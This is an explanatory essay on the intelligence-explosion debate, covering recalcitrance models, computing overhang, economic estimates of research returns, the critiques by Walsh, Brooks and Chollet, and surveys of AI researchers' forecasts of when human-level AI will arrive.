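
dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = I₀e^(t/k)

This is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = k/I, then

dI/dt = I²/k, which gives I = k/(D − t)

where D is the date at which I becomes infinite, as in von Foerster's doomsday forecast.

Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) added a slower case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. This cancels the effect of greater intelligence on the rate of improvement, so intelligence grows by the same amount every year. The table shows how long each case takes if the system starts at 1, the human level, and k is set so that it initially improves at a rate of 1 unit a year.

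| Recalcitrance | Twice human level | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (R = 1/I) | 6 months | 10.8 months | 11.9 months |
| Constant (R = 1) | 8.3 months | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Rises (R = I) | 1 year | 9 years | 99 years |

All three systems improve at the same speed on the first day, so nobody could tell them apart then.

Constant recalcitrance alone does not determine whether the takeoff is fast or slow, because the speed also depends on how long intelligence takes to double. A hundredfold gain takes 6.6 doublings, or about 6.6 weeks if intelligence doubles every week and 133 years if it doubles every twenty years.

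Bostrom had a reason to consider falling recalcitrance. As *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains, if a team of constant size always takes the same time to double a system's ability, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Bostrom offered the history of computer chips as an example. But Bloom and his colleagues found that the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so recalcitrance fell more slowly, roughly as 1/I^0.8. Chip density is probably not a fair measure of intelligence, but if it were, this decline would still be enough for a singularity in Bostrom's equation.

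### Computing overhang

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, because optimization power would probably rise while recalcitrance probably stayed the same or fell. Human-level AI would attract money and talent, and after the crossover the AI's own growing ability would add to the optimization power. He contrasted this with other ways of raising intelligence, such as better diets, which soon bring diminishing returns, and better organisations, where huge efforts make the world only about two percent more productive each year.

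Bostrom saw several possible sources of easy gains for AI. Programmers might find one last missing idea when everything else was ready. A machine that could read might quickly absorb everything on the internet. It might also be able to use a great deal of existing computing power.

This last possibility is a computing overhang. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg noted in 2010 that if software is what delays AI, hardware keeps getting cheaper during the delay, so the later the software arrives, the more sudden its effect. Suppose a $1 million computer could run a human-level mind, but nobody can write the program for another twenty years. If the price of computing halves every two years, $1 million will by then buy enough computing to run 1,024 such minds, or perhaps one that runs 1,024 times as fast.

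Grace found Bostrom's case weak. She asked why a machine would reach human level before anyone had used these easy gains. If reading the internet helps, developers should have had their systems read it long before then. She was right about text, since developers trained language models on much of the internet when the models were far below human level. They have also bought enormous numbers of chips for training.

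But another overhang remains, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI matches expert AI researchers, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if running costs are like today's, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Horvitz, who chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, is a co-author.

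Grace also doubted that the crossover would come soon. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster and its employees spent 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the feedback would save them only 0.05 percent of their time. To reach the crossover, a project must produce most of what it needs for its own work. AI companies are now much closer to this than Google was. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. This feedback is large but still too small for a crossover.

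### Attempts to measure recalcitrance

Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, as Benthall complained. Without them, the equation is close to a definition of recalcitrance, which counts as low compared with the effort if a system improves quickly and high if it stalls. The equation shows what follows from each assumption about recalcitrance but gives no reason to prefer one assumption over another.

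Benthall tried to supply one by studying prediction, because almost any plan needs it. A system can improve by calculating more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, and by running faster, up to the limit of its hardware. After that, it needs more data or more computers, which it must get from the outside world. These limits are real, but we can't infer from them how close present systems are to reaching them. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that Chalmers and Bostrom both failed to justify the growth they assumed. This is a fair criticism of their evidence, which economists have since tried to improve on.

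They usually replace intelligence with A, the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets from a given amount of computing power. They then assume that

dA/dt = cL^λ A^(1 − β)

where L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. If β is above 0, good ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the labour, so L grows in proportion to A and progress is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. When r is above 1, progress accelerates, and when it is below 1, progress fades.

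According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If λ is 1, these values mean that recalcitrance falls as AI improves, but more slowly than 1/I. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

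*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, sets the returns to spending on software research at a much smaller number, 0.14. This corresponds to λ alone, so it is not comparable with r. At 0.14, doubling the budget speeds up progress by about 10 percent. *GATE* started from a figure of 0.4 for human labour on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records. With λ at 0.4, growth would still speed up if β were below 0.4.

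Research also needs computers for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. In one version of their model, labour replaces computing power easily. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models, σ is about 0, so adding researchers without adding computers achieves almost nothing.

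*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a value of 0.61 for σ, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In the standard formula, if labour and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, even an infinite number of researchers would raise total research effort only about threefold when σ is 0.61 and about thirtyfold when it is 0.83. When σ is 1 or more, the increase has no limit. The same data are therefore compatible with both a runaway and hardly any acceleration.

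Ord also points out that every round of self-improvement takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more. In the table, the case of falling recalcitrance reached infinity after one year. If the system could improve only once every three months, it would instead be at 3.7 times human level after one year and about 3,200 times after two. Growth would still accelerate enormously, but a true singularity would be impossible unless the rounds became shorter without limit, which Ord considers highly unlikely. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because the returns could change later.

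The estimates also concern efficiency, so Ord calls the process they describe a "labour explosion". More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI model, or run them faster, but does not necessarily make them more intelligent. Ord regards models of a labour explosion as a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent.

A takeoff could be very disruptive even if the feedback loop soon ended. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

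## Walsh, Brooks and Chollet: objections from AI researchers

Chalmers and Bostrom were philosophers, and few of their critics had data. In 2016 and 2017 three people who had built AI systems raised objections from their own experience, though none of them thought human-level AI was impossible. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that a clever machine would be good at making itself cleverer. Rodney Brooks, who had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thought forecasters misjudged the pace of change. François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network software Keras, denied that an intelligence explosion was possible.

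### Walsh's arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) defined the singularity as the point when a machine can redesign itself so well that its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, but thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. He also noted that growth that looks exponential on one scale of intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

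Walsh began with Vinge's example of a dog that would not learn chess however fast it thought. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience, and Walsh doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that a machine might also have better mental representations than people do. The example is a good reply to arguments that rely on speed alone. But developers have used faster computers to train larger networks on more data, which made the programs more capable as well as quicker.

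Walsh also objected to treating human intelligence as a special threshold. Copernicus and Darwin had shown that people are less special than they thought, and it was unclear whether the threshold meant the intelligence of the average person or of the cleverest who ever lived. Some proponents answer that only people can design new intelligence. Walsh thought this assumed the conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to design a machine that starts runaway improvement. A better reason to expect a change near the human level is that people do the research now. Progress should speed up when machines can replace them, but the change may take several years if machines take over one task at a time.

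Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that doing a task well is different from being able to improve at it. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but a network that recognised speech could not improve deep learning. People also find it easier to learn a skill than to become better at learning, and IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century.

This was accurate in 2016, but events have weakened it more than any of his other arguments, because the distinction disappears when the task is AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. Anthropic still describes AI that can fully build itself as a future development.

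Two more arguments concern how far improvement can go. Like McDermott, Walsh pointed out that a machine's gains might shrink so quickly that its intelligence never passed a certain limit, but he had no data on whether they would. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* has since concluded, from a model of past software progress, that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Intelligence may also have a ceiling. For example, the sizes of primates' brains and social groups suggest that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh admitted that the ceiling could be close to the human level or far above it, so this argument helps little in forecasting.

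Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, pointed out that he had published similar objections a year before Walsh and still leaned towards expecting a singularity. He and Walsh could disagree because listing the obstacles doesn't show how strong any of them are.

### Problems whose cost keeps doubling

Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Suppose a computer has to find the best combination of n items by checking every one. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each added item doubles the work. A computer k times as fast can handle log₂ k more items in the same time. If it is a thousand times as fast, that is

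log₂ 1,000 = 9.97

or about ten more items. The table compares three kinds of problem, starting with a computer that can just manage 20 elements.

| Speed of computer | Work grows as the square of the size | Work doubles with each element | Work grows as the number of possible orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,024 times | 640 | 30 | 22 |
| 1,048,576 times | 20,480 | 40 | 24 |

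If computers double in speed every two years, the size of the problem they can solve in the third column grows by only one element in that time. No computer, however fast, can solve the harder problem of working out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

These limits apply to people too, so they don't show that machines can't be much better than people. Most of them also concern the worst case, as Walsh conceded. In 2006, for example, a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Checking every route would have taken vastly longer than the age of the universe, but they ruled out huge numbers of routes at once. Walsh had anticipated this objection and argued that even good shortcuts have limits, which is true, but people have to use shortcuts as well.

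A small gain in problem size can also produce a large gain in performance. Suppose each doubling of a chess program's speed raises its rating by 50 points. A thousandfold increase in speed then adds about 500 points, and the standard rating formula predicts that the faster program, though still far from perfect, will score about 95 percent against the slower one.

The mathematical results of 2026 illustrate the same point. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but OpenAI's unreleased model still solved or advanced hundreds of open problems in October. Complexity would be a better argument against a runaway if each small improvement in AI took twice as much work as the last, but Walsh did not show that it does. Ho and Whitfill's estimates from AI's own history suggest that research has not been getting harder that quickly.

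### Brooks on speed and single performances

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) described seven mistakes behind forecasts about AI, several of which concern speed. One forecast he was responding to was that robots would replace 950,000 of America's million grounds and maintenance workers within 10 to 20 years, but he knew of no robots doing that work.

One mistake is to judge a machine's general ability from a single performance. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say whether a Frisbee is edible and whether a three-month-old baby could play. In 2017 a program could write the same caption but could not answer either question. Language models can now answer both, but the warning still applies to other tasks. An AI system's success in proving a theorem is little evidence that a robot could help a frail person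 out of bed.

Another mistake is to assume that exponential growth will continue. When Brooks was raising money for research, he showed sponsors how much memory a $400 iPod had. The memory doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The doubling stopped once the device could hold almost anyone's entire music collection, because customers did not need more.

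Brooks thought AI did not even have a trend to extend. He saw deep learning as an isolated success that had taken thirty years, and thought no law could predict the next one. Progress since then has been more regular than this suggests. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved steadily from year to year. That trend could also stop if developers reached a physical limit or customers wanted nothing better.

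A third mistake is to expect new technology to spread quickly. Brooks had seen factories still using software from 1990, and a large maker of factory controllers told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid demonstration, that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these periods, he replied that people always mistakenly think their own time is different.

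ChatGPT is an exception to the second figure, since hundreds of millions of people were using it every week within three years of its release. Brooks may still be right that companies take much longer to reorganise their work around such a tool. But slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily delay an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use better research software as soon as it works.

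Brooks also argued that, unlike in films, superintelligence would not arrive in an otherwise unchanged world. People would first live with less intelligent machines, some of them merely annoying, and adapt. This has been accurate so far. But Good's argument was about what happens once machines do the research, and Brooks gave no reason to expect progress to stay as slow after that.

Brooks's main evidence that this was far away was that in 2017 no program could understand a page of code as well as a student who had been programming for a month. That argument no longer holds. In his January 2026 review, Brooks himself praised the rapid evolution of coding assistants, though he called coding a "narrow" field.

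### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In the latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he made early judgments on seven predictions, leaving 19 open. The table gives a selection, with his verdicts.

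| Prediction | Date he gave | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | In use by 2025 | Wrong: not yet achieved, in his view |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right: Waymo, the leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
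| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Right: under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Right: no robot can reliably give even one |
| A second US company launches people into orbit | By 2022 | Wrong: 2024 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Wrong: one company is rebuilding its fleet and the other has paused flights |
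| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic. His score somewhat overstates his foresight, because many of the predictions say only that something will not happen before a certain year. Such predictions count as right even if the event never happens, so a person who doubted everything would also have scored well. Predictions that something will happen by a certain year are a harder test. In all three predictions he got wrong in the table, he expected something too soon, which supports his view that technology takes longer than people think.

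He also decides what counts as fulfilling a prediction, though not always in his own favour. He does not consider Waymo's cars truly driverless, because they can get advice from remote staff, but he included them in the 50-city prediction and still expected to be right. He marked himself wrong about conversational agents even though chatbots can now store notes from earlier conversations.

His prediction of a "next big thing" was better than most forecasts of that time. He wrote that researchers were already working on it and had published papers about it, and the main paper behind language models had appeared in June 2017. But he had no idea it would be language models, and he says he was lucky with the date.

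The scorecard is better evidence about cars, robots and rockets than about an intelligence explosion, which would start in software. Brooks's newer predictions, for the decade to 2036, have a similar emphasis. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and language models to need many surrounding mechanisms to keep them under control.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

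Brooks's doubts were mostly about dates. Chollet's 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", made a stronger claim, roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve particular kinds of problem. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a person at being a person, so there is no truly general intelligence.
2. A brain needs a suitable body, environment and culture. Children who grow up in the wild do not learn language, and a better brain alone would achieve little.
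3. Most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions. No person could build human-level AI alone, and no AI could build a better AI alone.
4. Civilisation has been improving itself this way for a long time, but bottlenecks keep its progress roughly linear, even as the effort it puts into science grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his institute. He said he was testing only Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion, so even if all his rebuttals were right, they would not show that one was likely.

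Chollet supported his first claim with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. For example, twenty coin tosses can come out in 1,048,576 ways, and averaged over all of them, every method of predicting the next toss is right half the time.

But this treats every sequence as equally likely, and so assumes a world without patterns. After a thousand heads in a row, someone who believed in such a world would still give even odds on the next toss. Yudkowsky contrasted this with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

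(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. After a thousand heads and no tails, it gives 99.9 percent. It can learn any bias a coin might have, and it loses very little if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. Yudkowsky is clearly right that the theorem does not prevent one mind from being much more general than another in a world that has patterns.

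Yudkowsky also has the better argument about human geniuses. Chollet pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so differences between people are little evidence of what a brain a hundred times larger could do. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who saw that the smartest chimpanzees could not build rockets should have concluded that humans would never reach the Moon.

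Chollet and Yudkowsky were each partly right about culture. The success of training on human writing supports both Chollet's view that culture matters and Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI could simply "eat the Internet". A child needs many years to absorb a small part of human culture, while a company needs only minutes to copy everything a model has learned.

To show that a single mind could outdo a large group, Yudkowsky cited a game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four chess masters. The game shows that a thousand brains do not combine into one brain a thousand times as powerful. But chess favours Yudkowsky's argument because a team can make only one move at a time, whereas scientists and engineers can divide their work.

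### Bottlenecks and linear progress

Chollet's best argument was that scientific progress had been linear. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that researchers needed ever longer training and worked in ever narrower fields. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent progress had been linear, but blamed bureaucracy without giving evidence. His better reply was that an AI could copy knowledge directly, while every new scientist has to learn it from the beginning.

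Chollet went too far when he wrote that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has done so for long periods. Walsh's remark about scales is also a problem for Chollet's argument, because progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as Ho and colleagues found for AI.

In a later interview (AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*), Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up research, but he did not expect an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of a project that spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. If thinking took nine-tenths of the time, the project would become ten times as fast.

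Yudkowsky also allowed for such bottlenecks. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their experiments did not, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. The formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic gives almost the same answer, since 1,000^0.55 is about 45. A factor of 50 would fit ten years of progress into about ten weeks. But if labour replaces computing power as poorly as some estimates of σ suggest, the gain would be less than threefold. Chollet and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about how much the bottlenecks, which neither had measured, would slow progress.

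More recent work remains divided. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that a data shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is closer to Chollet's view and predicts that friction in developing models will keep progress more linear than exponential.

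### Chollet's puzzles and the mathematics of 2026

Chollet also designed a test, ARC-AGI, based on his view of intelligence. It consists of visual puzzles unlike any the AI has seen, so memorised answers should not help. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he called the first version the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He argued in a talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* that making models larger was no longer enough and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems.

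Scores have risen quickly since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version of the test rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. The third version, released in March, places an AI in an interactive environment without instructions on the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent, but only with a special setup.

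These results contradict Chollet's 2017 description of AI as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". They fit better with his later view, because the successful systems made progress partly by adapting during the test. A system can solve unfamiliar puzzles without being able to design a better system, so the results are not evidence of runaway self-improvement.

The mathematical results more directly challenge Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly. In 2017 he wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, which is hard to maintain after a single model solved or advanced hundreds of open problems. But mathematicians don't need laboratories or patients, so mathematics is one of the fields where his bottlenecks should matter least. He also thought medicine was progressing linearly, and a similar acceleration there would be much stronger evidence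 against him.

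## Surveys of AI researchers: dates and speed

Since 1972, people have surveyed AI researchers to learn what the profession as a whole expects. The surveys are best known for their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but several also include questions about how quickly superintelligence would follow. The typical forecast date stayed decades away for years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Researchers remain divided about the speed, and their views on it have hardly changed.

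### Small polls, 1972 to 2011

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long computers would take to reach "intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the answers: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these figures as percentages, but the total is only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, the median answer was fifty years, or about 2022. Michie also asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", and most of the others "substantial".

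In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the meeting that gave AI its name. Participants voted on how soon, at the earliest, machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 chose more than 50 years, 50 chose never, and nine chose 25 years or less.

Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel got much earlier dates from 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave even odds that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass a Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people at another specialist conference. The 35 who responded, 41 percent of those asked, gave a median date of 2050 for even odds of human-level machine intelligence.

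AI progressed too little between 2006 and 2009 to explain such a difference. Matching "every aspect of human intelligence" is harder than passing a Turing test, and people who attend a conference on AGI usually think it can be built.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom tried to survey a wider range of experts. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, because they thought the phrase "human-level" would put some people off. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine. They also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that. The table gives each group's median answers.

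| Group | Replies | Response rate | Even odds by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
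| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that the largest group came from AGI conferences, whose participants probably expected early success. The table supports his objection. The combined date of 2040 matches the AGI group's date, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The AGI group was also far more confident that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. In that group, 46 percent named brain emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most, compared with none of the most cited authors.

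### Surveys of machine learning authors

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues chose their sample more systematically. In 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could contact who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They also used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10 percent chance within nine years.

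In 2017, Walsh asked a wider range of experts almost the same question. His median dates, 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists, suggest that the result did not depend on asking machine learning specialists.

The forecast date barely changed for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. In the summer of 2022, a survey of 738 researchers also produced a date of 2060.

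In October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals gave a date of 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The wider sample does not explain the change, since researchers from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as those from the added venues.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' opinions about specific tasks less than their general sense of how far away human-level AI was.

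Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace, in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods from October 2025, promised the results soon.

The newest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has surveyed a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers since 2025. It also surveys "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

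In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 2050 figure is therefore conditional. Combining the two medians, which is only a rough guide to what any one person thinks, gives a chance by 2050 of

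0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent

and even odds arrive some years after that.

| Year of survey | Source | Replies | Response rate | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 polled | Unknown | Adult human level | About 2022 |
| 2009 | Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | 21 | Unknown | Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | 41% | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
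| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 524 | 20% | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 | 17% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
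| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | Not applicable | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if by 2100 |

The milestones differ too much to treat the whole column as one trend. The three surveys by Grace and her colleagues are the best evidence of change because they used nearly the same questions each time. The date from the 2026 survey is hard to compare with 2047. It suggests that expectations have moved later, especially as the institute left out physical work, but the panel includes many people outside AI research. Panellists also had to predict when their colleagues would agree that the milestone had been reached, which could be years after the event.

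Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier during this period. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI advanced faster over the following year and a half than experts had predicted.

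### How far wording moves the date

Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two groups' answers were decades apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

| Year of survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
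|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Nobody knows why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Before answering about all occupations, they estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the question about tasks did not. They may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the occupation question concerned only whether machines could do the work. In addition, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

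The answers about AI research are especially hard to reconcile. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to be able to do every task within 30 years, but did not expect them to be able to do an AI researcher's job for 109 years. Those who had studied in North America expected 74 and 124 years. In 2023, when respondents named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics. Good's argument depends on when machines can do AI research, so the later dates would delay an intelligence explosion until long after machines had supposedly surpassed people at everything.

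A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents in 2023 gave the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both methods should produce the same curve, but the first produced a 50 percent chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second by 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

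Even so, wording cannot explain the change after 2022, because the forecasts from both versions of the 2023 question were earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. The forecast date for all occupations also moved earlier.

Readers found another problem in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the expert panel. The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios, from slow to rapid, as the best description of progress by 2030, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 28 percent for the slow scenario, because they expected that share of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its report.

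### Who answers

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent, so its results could be badly misleading if people with strong opinions were more likely to reply. To reduce this risk, the team mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paid respondents. In the 2016 survey, researchers who did not reply had more citations on average than those who did (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field, but neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates a respondent gave.

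Forecasts differed far more by the region where respondents had studied. In 2016 the combined forecast for all tasks was 30 years away among people who had studied in Asia and 74 among those who had studied in North America. In 2023 the forecast from people who had studied in Asia was still 11 years earlier than everyone else's. They were also somewhat less likely to reply, so the overall date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied.

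Critics have suspected the organisers of a bias towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how they asked about human extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used an open question to ask more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and reported "a very different story". Grace answers that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4 percent. In her own survey, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction, 5 percent, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the figure did not come from a few worried people, but it is weaker evidence about the dates, which she did not test in the same way.

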